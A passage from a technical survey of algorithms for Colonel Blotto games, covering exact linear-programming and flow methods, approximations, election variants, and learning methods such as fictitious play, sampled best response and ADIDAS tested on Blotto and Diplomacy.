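Everything therefore rests on finding a best response quickly. Let payoff_h(x) be the expected payoff from sending x soldiers to battlefield h against the opponent's marginals, and let V_h(m) be the most that m soldiers can earn on battlefields h to k. On the last battlefield, all remaining soldiers go in, so V_k(m) = payoff_k(m). For the earlier battlefields,

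V_h(m) = max over x from 0 to m of [payoff_h(x) + V_(h+1)(m−x)].

The calculation works backwards from the last battlefield to the first. V₁(n) is the best possible payoff, and the choices of x that attain the maxima give the allocation. This is dynamic programming: there are about nk values to compute, each from at most n + 1 options, so the cost is O(n²k). For a hundred soldiers on ten battlefields, it means comparing about 50,000 sums instead of trillions of allocations. (With a sum in place of the maximum, a similar recursion can sample allocations, as a learning algorithm of 2022 does.)

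For example, suppose two players have 4 soldiers each, and three battlefields are worth 2, 1 and 1. The opponent plays (2, 1, 1) or (2, 2, 0) with equal probability, and ties split the value equally. The opponent then always places 2 soldiers on the first battlefield, 1 or 2 on the second, and 1 or 0 on the third.

| Soldiers | payoff₁ | payoff₂ | payoff₃ = V₃ | V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
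| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |

The entry V₂(3) = 1.5, for instance, comes from sending two soldiers to the second battlefield and one to the third. Sending 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 soldiers to the first battlefield gives totals of 1.75, 1.5, 2, 2.75 and 2.25, respectively. The best choice is 3, and the remaining soldier earns the most on the third battlefield, so the best response is (3, 0, 1), which earns 2.75.

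The two sides have equal armies and the battlefields are worth 4 in total, so no response to an equilibrium strategy can earn more than 2. The opponent's mixture fails this test, and the oracle would return (3, 0, 1) as the violated constraint. If the opponent instead plays (2, 1, 1) or (4, 0, 0) with equal probability, the same calculation gives V₁(4) = 2, so that mixture is an equilibrium strategy.

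### From marginals back to allocations

The outer ellipsoid method ends with an optimal set of marginals, which Ahmadinejad and colleagues turn into probabilities over allocations using a classical result on polyhedra. Any point of a polyhedron in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of its corners, and an algorithm can find those corners using the same routine that optimises linear functions. Each corner is a single allocation, and the weights serve as probabilities. A player with a hundred soldiers and ten battlefields therefore needs at most 1,011 of the 4.26 trillion possible allocations.

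The algorithm runs in polynomial time but is very slow. For n soldiers and k battlefields, Beaglehole and colleagues estimate its running time at roughly n¹³k¹⁴, while Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016), in *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game*, put it at n¹²k⁴. With a hundred soldiers on ten battlefields, these estimates give 10⁴⁰ and 10²⁸ steps, ignoring constants, and even the smaller figure exceeds the 1.8 × 10²⁵ cells of the full payoff table. The algorithm takes fewer steps than the table has cells only in larger games. With a hundred soldiers on a hundred battlefields, the table has about 2 × 10¹¹⁷ cells, while the estimates are 10⁵⁴ and 10³² steps. In the conference version, Behnezhad and colleagues (2017) omit the exponents and call the algorithm "practically impossible to run".

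### Strategies as flows

Behnezhad and colleagues removed the need for the ellipsoid method by adding variables to the program. Extra variables can make a program smaller by reducing the number of inequalities it needs. For example, expressing |x₁| + … + |x_d| ≤ 1 using only the x's takes 2^d inequalities, one for each combination of signs. With extra variables tᵢ, we can instead require that each tᵢ be at least xᵢ and at least −xᵢ, and that the t's add up to at most 1. This takes 2d + 1 inequalities.

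For Blotto, the extra variables come from a layered graph. It has k + 1 layers with n + 1 points in each, and point m in layer h means that the first h battlefields have received m soldiers in total. An edge from point m in one layer to point m + s in the next means sending s soldiers to the next battlefield. Paths from point 0 in layer 0 to point n in layer k correspond one-to-one with allocations. With three soldiers, for example, the allocation (0, 1, 2) is the path 0 → 0 → 1 → 3.

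A mixed strategy becomes a flow of one unit through the graph, where the flow on each edge is the total probability of the allocations whose paths use it. The program needs only three constraints to ensure that the edge values form a valid flow: no value is negative, one unit leaves the start and arrives at the end, and the amount entering every other point equals the amount leaving it. These constraints also enforce the budget, because each point represents how many soldiers the player has already used. For a hundred soldiers on ten battlefields, the graph has 51,510 edges.

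Different mixed strategies can produce the same flow. With four soldiers and four battlefields, a player might choose with equal probability between (1, 1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 2), or between (1, 1, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 2, 0). All four paths pass through the point where two soldiers have been assigned to the first two battlefields, so exchanging their second halves leaves the flow unchanged. The marginals, and hence the payoffs, also stay the same.

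To turn a flow back into allocations, the player picks any path that carries flow, gives the path's allocation a probability equal to the smallest flow on the path's edges, subtracts that amount from each of those edges, and repeats until no flow remains. Each pass empties at least one edge, so there are at most as many passes as edges.

The payoff constraints also shrink. The opponent's best response is the path with the greatest total payoff through the opponent's own layered graph. The dynamic program finds it by taking maxima, which are not linear, but inequalities can do the same job. Let D_h(m) be a variable for the most the opponent can earn by sending m soldiers to the first h battlefields, and W_h(s) the opponent's expected payoff from sending s soldiers to battlefield h. The program requires

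D_h(m) ≥ D_(h−1)(m−s) + W_h(s) for every s from 0 to m.

Any values that satisfy these inequalities are at least as large as the true maxima, so an upper limit on the final D also limits the opponent's payoff from every allocation. Because W_h(s) is linear in player 1's flow, the whole problem is one linear program with about n²k variables and n²k constraints.

Behnezhad and colleagues also argue that, apart from constant factors, no linear program for the problem can have fewer constraints than theirs. Their proof uses edges that carry more than half the army. An allocation can contain at most one such edge, so by a theorem of Mihalis Yannakakis, any description of the strategies needs at least as many inequalities as there are such edges, about n²k/8. As printed, the proof applies to the flow variables, so it seems to leave open whether the marginals alone, which are enough to compute the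 payoffs, have a shorter description.

The older ellipsoid method applies to a wider range of games. Ahmadinejad and colleagues prove that it works for any two-player zero-sum game in which short vectors represent the strategies, the payoff is bilinear in those vectors, and a linear function can be optimised quickly over the allowed actions. One of their examples is the matching duel, in which each player pairs up all the points of a network and wins a randomly chosen point by joining it to a partner along a heavier edge than the opponent did. The ellipsoid method can solve this game because a fast algorithm exists for finding best matchings. However, Thomas Rothvoß proved that no polynomial-size linear program describes the set of matchings, which rules out a compact description like the one for Blotto.

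### Running times, and whether the method is polynomial

An ordinary solver can solve the smaller program directly. *Fast and Simple Solutions of Blotto Games* (Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the work, reports running times for this on a dual-core machine with 8 GB of memory. The constraint counts in these results exclude the non-negativity constraints.

| Battlefields | Soldiers | Constraints | Time |
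|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 against 20 | 3,595 | 3.6 seconds |
| 10 | 30 against 30 | 7,320 | 31 seconds |
| 20 | 20 against 20 | 6,535 | 46 seconds |
| 20 | 25 against 30 | 12,595 | 52 seconds |
| 20 | 30 against 30 | 13,210 | 9 minutes 13 seconds |

In the largest game, each player has about 19 trillion allocations. The last two rows have nearly the same number of constraints but differ tenfold in time, so the time depends on more than the size of the program. The results also show that, with equally valuable battlefields, payoffs in the discrete game are close to those in Roberson's solution for divisible budgets, especially when soldiers greatly outnumber battlefields.

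Sources disagree about whether this method runs in polynomial time in the worst case. Beaglehole and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the algorithm of Ahmadinejad and colleagues was still the only one that provably found exact solutions in polynomial time for arbitrary parameters. The disagreement comes from the choice of solver. Behnezhad and colleagues ran their tests with the simplex method, which is usually fast but can take exponential time on some inputs. However, their 2017 linear program has polynomial size, so solving it with an interior-point method or the ellipsoid method gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

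Beaglehole and colleagues remark that even the more practical methods could not handle more than a few hundred soldiers. The limit is lower when there are many battlefields. *Efficient Computation of Approximate Equilibria in Discrete Colonel Blotto Games* (Vu, Loiseau and Silva, 2018) reports that the code of Behnezhad and colleagues took more than a day on a laptop for a game with 45 battlefields and 75 soldiers.

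### An approximation for many battlefields

Vu and colleagues responded by giving up exactness. For every battlefield, each player draws a random number from the marginals that Schwartz and colleagues used for divisible budgets, then divides the army in proportion to the numbers drawn. (A weaker player who draws 0 everywhere starts again.)

The draws are independent, so their total varies and the players have to rescale them, which distorts the marginals. With many battlefields, the total is usually close to its average and the distortion is small. The difficult coupling problem of the continuous game therefore becomes easy to solve if a small error is acceptable.

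The last step is to round to whole soldiers while keeping the total the same. Suppose 10 soldiers divide into 3.4, 4.3 and 2.3. Rounding each number separately gives 3, 4 and 2, which leaves one soldier out. The algorithm instead rounds the running totals 3.4, 7.7 and 10 to 3, 8 and 10, and takes the differences, which are 3, 5 and 2.

Vu and colleagues prove that no player can gain more than a share ε of the total value by deviating. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, ε is at most the larger of 1/√k and k/n₂, where k is the number of battlefields and n₂ is the weaker player's number of soldiers. This bound is small only when there are many battlefields and far more soldiers than battlefields. The second term is the larger one until the weaker player has about k^1.5 soldiers, which is 1,000 for a hundred battlefields.

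Drawing an allocation takes almost no time. Most of the work in the experiments went into measuring the error. Vu and colleagues estimated the marginals from many draws and then ran the best-response dynamic program. With 20 battlefields and armies of 50 and 60, this took 0.49 seconds in total, compared with 2,540 seconds for the exact method. The payoffs differed from the equilibrium payoffs by at most 0.66 per cent of the total value. With 50 battlefields and armies of 100 and 120, it took 2.8 seconds, while the exact method took more than a day and a half. The largest test, with 200 battlefields and armies of 10,000 and 12,000, took 3.3 hours.

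A small difference in payoffs measures only how the two approximate strategies perform against each other, so it doesn't show that a strategy is hard to exploit. The best-response calculation is the right way to check this, and a user can run it for any game.

### Where the constant sum matters, and an exception with many players

All these programs maximise the payoff that a player can guarantee, which gives an equilibrium only because one player's gain is the other's loss. Ahmadinejad and colleagues observe that when payoffs don't sum to a constant, Blotto on just two battlefields can encode any two-player game. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) proves that finding an equilibrium remains PPAD-hard under more natural non-constant-sum payoffs.

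Adding players usually causes the same trouble, but polymatrix Blotto, studied by Gupta and Mehta (2018) in *Nash equilibrium Computation in Resource Allocation Games*, is an exception. Each player chooses one allocation and uses it against every neighbour in a network, and the player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from these two-player contests. If three players send 4, 5 and 6 soldiers to a battlefield, the player with 5 beats one opponent and loses to the other, whereas in ordinary multiplayer Blotto that player would lose the battlefield.

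The difference matters because winning an ordinary battlefield requires beating all opponents at once. The probability of doing so is a product of terms from different opponents' strategies, so it is not linear in those terms. In the polymatrix game, each contest involves only one opponent, so a player's payoff from a fixed allocation is a sum that is linear in the others' marginals.

Gupta and Mehta require the payoffs of all players together to add up to zero, whatever they do. An individual pair need not balance, so the model can include teams whose members help each other against other teams. They solve the program

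minimise Σᵢ wᵢ, subject to wᵢ ≥ uᵢ(a′, x̂₋ᵢ) for every player i and every allocation a′.

Each wᵢ is at least what player i could earn with a best response, which is at least what player i actually earns. The actual payoffs add up to zero, so the sum of the wᵢ cannot be negative. At a Nash equilibrium, every player earns as much as a best response would, so the sum can reach zero. If the sum is zero, nobody can gain by deviating, so solving the program finds an equilibrium. The program again has too many constraints to list. Gupta and Mehta add up each player's expected payoffs against all neighbours, then handle the constraints with the ellipsoid method and the same O(n²k) dynamic program.

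### Winning a majority

A candidate for the US presidency needs a majority of the electoral votes, and extra votes are worth nothing. *From Battlefields to Elections* (Behnezhad, Blum and colleagues, 2018) used an example to show that a strategy with a high expected payoff can still usually lose. In the example, two strategies each win 280 of the 538 votes on average. The first wins either 270 or 290 votes with equal probability, so it always wins the election. The second wins 260 votes nine times in ten and 460 otherwise, so it loses nine elections in ten.

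A payoff of 1 for winning a majority and 0 otherwise is not additive across battlefields, so the marginals no longer determine the expected payoff. The best-response recursion also fails, because it treats each battlefield's payoff separately.

Behnezhad and colleagues therefore look for strategies that reach a target payoff u with probability at least q, whatever the opponent does. They prove that strategies with the best expected payoff can be arbitrarily poor by this standard. When q is 1, randomising doesn't help, so the task is to find the best single allocation. Finding the opponent's best reply is a knapsack problem, in which the opponent chooses the most valuable set of battlefields whose defenders it has enough soldiers to match. The algorithm assumes a simpler opponent who picks battlefields greedily by value per soldier, and compares the resulting allocation with putting the whole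 army on the most valuable battlefield. The better of the two guarantees at least half the best possible target.

For other values of q the guarantees are weaker. If a strategy exists that reaches u with probability q, the algorithm finds one that reaches u/8 with probability q/2 when all battlefields have equal value. When values differ, the target also shrinks by a factor that grows with log k. These worst-case guarantees don't help much in an election, where a candidate who needs 270 electoral votes gains nothing from winning only a fraction of them.

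Behnezhad, Blum and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games*, get much closer to the optimum by limiting the player to a small, fixed number of allocations. The best probabilities for these allocations can be unequal. In one example, the player has 4 soldiers and the opponent has 6. Three battlefields are worth 5 points each and a fourth is worth 10, the opponent wins ties, and the player wants at least 10 points. Choosing among four allocations with equal probability achieves this with probability at most 1/4. The player can raise that to 2/5 by choosing (0, 0, 0, 4) with probability 2/5 and each of (1, 1, 2, 0), (1, 2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1, 0) with probability 1/5.

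Limiting the number of allocations also rules out ordinary linear programming, because the average of two good solutions may be a bad one. Suppose both sides have 2 soldiers, there are two equal battlefields, and the opponent wins ties. A player who chooses (0, 2) or (2, 0) with equal probability wins a battlefield at least half the time. Listing the same two allocations in the opposite order gives an equally good solution, but averaging the two lists entry by entry gives (1, 1) every time, which loses both battlefields if the opponent also plays (1, 1). The 2019 paper divides the possible solutions into regions where averaging good solutions gives another good one, and shows that polynomially many regions are enough to get close to the optimum.

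Behnezhad and colleagues prove that finding an optimal strategy is complete for exponential time if the payoff can be any function of the two players' full allocations. A polynomial-time algorithm therefore requires some restriction on the payoff, such as additivity.

### Costs, battlefield games and specialised soldiers

Later work extended the layered graph to games that at first seem unsuited to it. In *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (Kaźmierowski, 2025), players pay both to obtain soldiers and to assign them to particular battlefields. This spending goes to neither player, so the game is not constant-sum.

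Adding each player's costs to the opponent's payoff makes the game zero-sum. The equilibria stay the same because a player cannot influence the opponent's spending, so the addition doesn't change which allocation is best. An extra battlefield receives the unused soldiers and accounts for the cost of the army as a whole. The flow program then applies, with about n²k variables and constraints.

Unlike in a constant-sum game, a player's original payoff can vary from one equilibrium to another. Suppose there are two battlefields, and each player can buy up to 2 soldiers at a cost of 1 each. A player gains 1 for each battlefield won and loses 1 for each battlefield lost. In one equilibrium, both players buy nothing and each earns 0. In another, both send one soldier to each battlefield, tie everywhere, and each earns −2.

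*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025) replaces the comparison of troop numbers with a separate zero-sum game on each battlefield. A political party, for instance, first divides its money among states and then decides how to spend it within each one. Each local game's payoffs depend on how many soldiers both sides sent, although neither side sees the other's allocation. The paper adds variables to the flow for the probability of sending a given number of soldiers to a battlefield and choosing a given action there. The game still has a polynomial-size linear program if the total payoff is the sum of the battlefield payoffs.

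If the total payoff is replaced by the expected payoff on the worst battlefield, a Nash equilibrium may not exist. One does exist when only the player trying to raise this minimum has soldiers to allocate, as in some security problems where a defender protects several sites, and a linear program can find it.

The flow method can handle a fixed number of resource types, such as money and staff, but the program grows to about n^(2c)·k constraints for c types. *Computational Analyses of the Electoral College* (Dehghani, Saleh and colleagues, 2021) considers soldiers who each have a separate strength on each battlefield, as a submarine is useful at sea and useless on land. Finding a best response is then NP-hard, even against a single known allocation. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a payoff within a factor of about √n of the best, so the first algorithm no longer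 has the oracle it depends on. The paper obtains approximate solutions only by relaxing the budget so that a player may use the same soldier more than once.

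## 2020 to 2024: general-purpose learning algorithms tested on Blotto

The algorithms of 2016 to 2019 are fast because a Blotto payoff is a sum over battlefields. Many games lack this structure, so other researchers look for methods that need only the players' payoffs for each combination of actions. Blotto has long been an example for such methods. In 1971 Penn proposed a generalised multiplier method for a large class of games that, according to Dziubiński, includes Blotto. Around 2020, machine-learning researchers began using small Blotto games to test algorithms intended for much larger games.

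### A small stand-in for Diplomacy

In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), Anthony, Eccles and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained programs to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies around a map of Europe. All players write orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously. The team estimated that the players have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ possible combinations of orders in a single turn. Computing an exact best response is infeasible at that size, so they also studied their algorithms on Blotto.

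They chose Blotto partly because the number of possible actions also grows combinatorially. Players move simultaneously, so they have to randomise, which is hard for standard learning algorithms. Other researchers had already used the game to study how people play. Small versions of it also let a computer calculate exactly how far a strategy is from equilibrium.

In their version, the player who wins the most battlefields receives 1 and the losers share −1. Players who tie for the most share the 1, and everyone receives 0 if all players tie. The payoffs add up to zero across players. As in the election games of the previous section, a player's payoff is not a sum of separate payoffs from each battlefield, so the best-response recursion and the flow program do not apply directly.

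| Players (p) | Soldiers each (n) | Battlefields (k) | Allocations per player (N) | Joint outcomes (Nᵖ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 66 | 4,356 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 496 | 246,016 |
| 2 | 15 | 4 | 816 | 665,856 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1,001 | 1,002,001 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 3,003 | 9,018,009 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 66 | 287,496 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 45 | 4,100,625 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 28 | 17,210,368 |

A computer can store the full payoff table for each of these games. For games with more players, Anthony and colleagues had to use fewer soldiers so that the joint strategies would fit in memory.

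The paper also describes three ways Blotto differs from Diplomacy. A Blotto equilibrium tends to use a large share of the allocations, while many moves in Diplomacy are weak and good ones are hard to find. A Blotto player with several opponents can hardly single one out, but most attacks in Diplomacy have a particular target. Blotto also ends after one turn, so an algorithm doesn't need to estimate how good a position will be later. The first difference matters most for the results below, because many of the experiments pick candidate allocations at random, which works much better when good allocations are common.

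### Responding to the last round or to the whole history

The simplest algorithm tested is iterated best response, in which each player keeps switching to a best response to the opponents' latest strategies. In Blotto, this process can cycle. For example, with ten soldiers per player and three battlefields, (5, 4, 1) beats (4, 3, 3), (3, 5, 2) beats (5, 4, 1), and (4, 3, 3) beats (3, 5, 2).

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, responds to the whole history instead. In round t, each player finds a best response bᵗ to the average of the opponents' past play, and adds it to their own average strategy σ with weight 1/t:

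σᵗ = (1 − 1/t) σᵗ⁻¹ + (1/t) bᵗ.

Suppose the opponent has played (4, 3, 3) and (5, 4, 1) once each. The reply (3, 5, 2) loses to the first and beats the second, but (1, 5, 4) beats both, so fictitious play would choose it over (3, 5, 2). Once the history is varied enough, no single allocation can beat every allocation in it.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategies in fictitious play converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but they may not do so with more players. Anthony and colleagues proved that a continuous-time version of fictitious play still converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) in games with many players.

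To measure progress, they used NashConv, which adds up how much each player could gain by deviating alone:

NashConv(σ) = Σᵢ [maxₐ′ uᵢ(a′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)].

NashConv is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Because it is a sum over players, it is at least as large as the ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium. Its maximum in the two-player games above is 2, which any pair of fixed allocations reaches because each player could get a payoff of 1 by best-responding to the other's allocation.

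For games with more players they also used CCEDist, which measures the distance from a CCE. If μ is the joint distribution of everyone's allocations over all the rounds, then

CCEDist(μ) = Σᵢ max(0, maxₐ′ E[uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)]),

where E is the average over joint allocations a drawn from μ. This is the sum of the players' average regrets, with negative regrets counted as zero. The calculation keeps the opponents' choices from the same round together, since they may be correlated.

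With ten soldiers on three battlefields, fictitious play steadily reduced NashConv, while iterated best response remained fully exploitable in every round. Anthony and colleagues tried spreading the response evenly over all tied best responses. The resulting strategies were not fully exploitable, but NashConv didn't fall over time.

A softer version of fictitious play did make progress. It gives each allocation a probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the allocation's expected payoff and λ controls how strongly the player favours better allocations. Large values of λ worked best, but for any fixed λ the process levels off at a compromise between high payoffs and random play, not at a Nash equilibrium.

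### Sampling a best response

Exact fictitious play becomes slow as the number of allocations grows. With 3,003 allocations per player, comparing every allocation with every possible reply takes about 9 million payoff look-ups. Diplomacy is far too large for this, so Anthony and colleagues developed sampled best response. The algorithm draws B combinations of opponents' actions from their current strategies and C candidate actions for the player. It then scores each candidate c by its average payoff against the same B samples,

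Q(c) = (1/B) Σⱼ uᵢ(c, bⱼ),

and picks the candidate with the highest score. Using the same samples for every candidate reduces the noise in the comparison. With B = 10 and C = 50, a response takes only 500 look-ups, however many allocations there are.

In two-player Blotto, fictitious play with these settings produced its first strategy within milliseconds, thousands of times sooner than exact fictitious play. It also reached a NashConv of about 0.2, a tenth of the maximum, much earlier. In four games of increasing size, it was 1,203, 1,421, 2,400 and 2,834 times faster than the exact method. In the game with 3,003 allocations, it reached in one second an accuracy that took the exact method more than three hours.

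This advantage holds only up to a certain accuracy. A candidate that happens to beat ten sampled opponents may do poorly against the opponents' full strategy, so the sampled version eventually stops improving and the exact version overtakes it.

Exact fictitious play is also a slow baseline for two-player games of this size. The two players' payoffs add up to zero, so the standard linear program finds an equilibrium even when the payoffs are not additive. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by many of the same researchers, reports that good solvers need only several seconds for a two-player game with 888 actions. Two of the Blotto games in the table are about that size. The speed-ups therefore show how much sampling helps fictitious play, not that sampling was the fastest way to solve these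 games.

Sampling had a similar advantage in the games with three or more players, to which linear programming doesn't extend. With B = 10 and C = 25, sampled fictitious play took at most one second to reach accuracies that exact fictitious play needed far longer to match. The exact method took more than 10,000 seconds to catch up in the five-player game and hadn't caught up after 25,000 seconds in the four-player game. In the three-player game, it overtook the sampled version.

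The number of opponent samples, B, determined how close the sampled version could get to equilibrium. When B was small, progress stopped early, and considering only two to four candidates worked best, because the top scorer in a larger set is more likely to have won by chance. Considering more candidates helped when B was larger. With 64 candidates and 64 opponent samples, the algorithm brought CCEDist down to 0.3 or less in the four- and five-player games. After six hours, exact fictitious play was still more than three times further from equilibrium.

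Anthony and colleagues modified iterated best response by replacing its exact responses with sampled ones and making each new strategy the average of many sampled responses to the previous strategy. Their most surprising result came from long runs with B = 2 and C = 16, in which they tried several sources of candidates. The best versions ended up about as close to equilibrium as fictitious play with sampled responses, even though each strategy responded only to the one before it. Random sampling produces different responses on different draws, which provides the mixing that exact best responses lack.

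The result carried over to Diplomacy. One program trained by iterated sampled best response scored 20.7 per cent against six copies of DipNet, the previous best program, where seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent. One copy of DipNet scored 1.8 per cent against six of the new programs. Still, the new programs were far from equilibrium. The strongest opponents the team designed to exploit them won 48 per cent of games against six copies.

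### Following a path to a Nash equilibrium

A low CCEDist shows only that play is close to a CCE. Gemp and colleagues wanted to approximate Nash equilibria in games with several players, so that they could rank Diplomacy programs by how often each would be chosen in equilibrium. Their largest ranking game had seven players each choosing among 21 programs, which gives 1.8 billion joint outcomes.

Their method is called ADIDAS, short for average deviation incentive descent with adaptive sampling. It reduces NashConv by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting all the players' probabilities in the direction that lowers NashConv fastest. Gradient descent alone can get stuck where no small adjustment lowers NashConv, even though players could still gain by deviating.

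ADIDAS therefore starts with an easier game, in which each player receives a bonus for randomising. The bonus is τ times the entropy of the player's strategy, −Σₐ x(a) ln x(a), where x(a) is the probability of allocation a. Entropy is highest when all allocations are equally likely. An equilibrium of the modified game is called a quantal response equilibrium, and in it

x(a) is proportional to exp(u(a)/τ),

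where u(a) is the expected payoff of a against the other players. This is the same rule as in the softer version of fictitious play, with λ = 1/τ. The number τ is called the temperature. If one allocation earns 0.1 more than another, it is about 1.1 times as likely when τ = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely when τ = 0.01.

As the temperature becomes infinite, the equilibrium approaches uniform random play. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proved in 1995 that, in almost all games, a unique path of equilibria leads from there to one particular Nash equilibrium as the temperature falls to zero. ADIDAS is designed to follow this path. At each step, it draws an allocation for every player. For each pair of players, it looks up the payoffs for all combinations of their allocations while keeping the other players' allocations fixed. It estimates the gradient from these payoffs. Once the estimated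 NashConv of the modified game is low enough, ADIDAS halves the temperature and continues.

Sampling can bias the estimate. Gemp and colleagues give an example in which the opponent plays two actions with equal probability. The player's first action always earns 0, the second earns 1 against one opponent action and −2 against the other, and the third does the reverse. The first is best on average, since the others average −0.5. But a player who sees only one sampled opponent action will always think the second or third is best. The entropy bonus reduces this bias by giving some weight to every action. ADIDAS reduces it further by averaging payoff estimates over recent steps. Some bias remains, so there is no proof that the algorithm converges.

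Gemp and colleagues tested ADIDAS on two Blotto games. One had four players with ten soldiers each on three battlefields, giving 66 allocations per player and about 19 million joint outcomes. The other had three players and about 23 million joint outcomes. Each player had 286 allocations, which is the number of ways to divide ten soldiers among four battlefields.

They compared it with Gambit, a standard software package for computing equilibria, by running six of its solvers on the four-player game with a limit of one hour each. Only one, enumpoly, returned any equilibria. It found 36 versions of the same arrangement, in which two players send all their soldiers to one battlefield and the other two each take a separate one. The players who share a battlefield can't gain by moving soldiers, because an opponent already has ten on each of the other battlefields. These equilibria give different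 players different strategies, but a ranking needs a symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone uses the same strategy.

Gambit's solver based on the Govindan–Wilson method, which many researchers regarded as the state of the art, would have needed an estimated 53,000 hours, or about six years. Another solver, which follows the same path as ADIDAS but uses exact calculations, reached a NashConv of 0.066 after 101 minutes when stopped at a temperature of 1. ADIDAS reached a lower NashConv in about three minutes on one processor.

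Other games separated ADIDAS from its competitors more clearly than Blotto did. In some of the Blotto tests, two no-regret algorithms related to multiplicative weights also reached low values quickly, so a large action set alone doesn't make a game hard for no-regret learning. These algorithms have no general guarantee of finding a Nash equilibrium, and Gemp and colleagues used two other games with far fewer actions to show them failing.

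Sampling was also of limited benefit at this size. With symmetry taken into account, the four-player table has 864,501 distinct entries, and one step of ADIDAS can read up to 4,356 of them. About 200 such steps read as many payoffs as the whole table contains. Sampling helps much more in the Diplomacy ranking, where each payoff is an average over simulated matches that take between three minutes and three hours.

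### A measure that sampling does not bias

Gemp returned to the problem of bias with Marris and Piliouras in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023), which replaced NashConv with a quantity whose estimates from random samples are correct on average.

Their starting point is that a player who uses every allocation in equilibrium must earn the same from each, since otherwise the player would drop the worse ones. They therefore measure how unequal the payoffs are:

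L(x) = Σᵢ ηᵢ Σₐ [uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − ūᵢ]²,

where ūᵢ is the plain average of player i's expected payoffs over all N allocations and ηᵢ is a positive weight. When L is zero, all allocations are equally good for every player, so no one can gain by deviating.

Squaring a single noisy estimate would still cause bias. For example, if a quantity is 1 or −1 with equal probability, its true average is 0, but its square is always 1. The product of two independent samples is also 1 or −1 with equal probability, so it correctly averages 0. Multiplying independent samples in this way gives an unbiased estimate of L, but it would not work for NashConv, because NashConv contains a maximum.

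In many equilibria, players never use some allocations, and L need not be zero at these equilibria. Gemp and colleagues therefore add the entropy bonus again, which gives every allocation a positive probability. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the bonus introduces an error of at most τ times the sum of ln N over the players. With four players and 66 allocations each, this bound is about 16.8τ, so keeping it below 0.01 requires a temperature τ below 0.0006.

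They tested ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the same two Blotto games as in 2021. It reached a low error but not zero. They attribute this to saddle points, where the gradient is zero although some direction still leads downhill. Another possible cause is that they set the temperature to zero in this experiment. L can then reach zero only if every allocation is equally good, which need not be true at any equilibrium of these games. (The paper also mentions running seven Gambit solvers on four-player Blotto, one more than in 2021. Again only one returned an equilibrium within an hour.)

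The paper also gives a method that searches the whole space of strategies by gradually refining a grid around promising points. Under certain conditions on the game, its error is guaranteed to shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2d+4)) after T samples, where d is half the total number of actions of all the players. For four players with 66 allocations each, d is 132. At that rate, halving the error would take about 2²⁶⁸ times as many samples (more than 10⁸⁰). Gemp and colleagues demonstrated the method on a game with only two actions per player.

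### Starting small and adding best responses

ADIDAS and its successor store a probability for every allocation. With a hundred soldiers on ten battlefields, that would take about 34 terabytes per player. Fictitious play with sampled responses could instead store only the allocations it has chosen, a much shorter list. But measuring its exact distance from equilibrium would still require a best response, and under the majority payoff the obvious way to find one is to try every allocation. This is why the DeepMind experiments could report exact distances only for small games. With additive payoffs, the dynamic program finds a best response without trying every allocation.

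McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double oracle method in 2003 for two-player zero-sum games. It starts with a few actions for each player and finds an equilibrium of this small game. It then computes each player's best response in the full game to the opponent's equilibrium strategy. If neither player gains by switching to their best response, the equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. Otherwise, the method adds the new actions to the small game and repeats.

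For example, suppose both players start with only (2, 1, 1) in the earlier additive game with 4 soldiers per player and three battlefields worth 2, 1 and 1. Each earns 2 by symmetry. A best response in the full game is (3, 1, 0), which earns 2.5, so the method adds it to both lists. In the enlarged game both players choose (3, 1, 0), and the best response to that is (4, 0, 0), which again earns 2.5. Once the lists include (4, 0, 0), the small game has an equilibrium in which both players choose it. No response to it earns more than 2 in the full game, so the method can stop after considering three of the 15 allocations.

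Larger games usually require mixed strategies, but the lists may still be much shorter than N, because additive games have equilibrium strategies that use few allocations. But the double oracle method may not find such a short list, and in the worst case it adds most of the allocations.

In *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2021), Adam, Horčík and colleagues extended the method to two-player zero-sum games with infinitely many actions. They proved that it converges to a Nash equilibrium and reaches any given accuracy in finitely many steps. It outperformed fictitious play on several games, and their most detailed experiments used a version of Blotto with divisible budgets. They studied continuous games, in which payoffs change gradually with the players' choices. Ordinary Blotto is not continuous, because a tiny increase in force can win a whole battlefield.

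Finding the best responses is the hard part. In *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks*, Martin and Sandholm (2022) note that earlier double oracle work on Blotto used mixed-integer linear programming, a general optimisation technique that can be slow on large problems. They argue that this approach doesn't scale to games with many dimensions and general payoffs. With more than two players, even solving the small game becomes hard.

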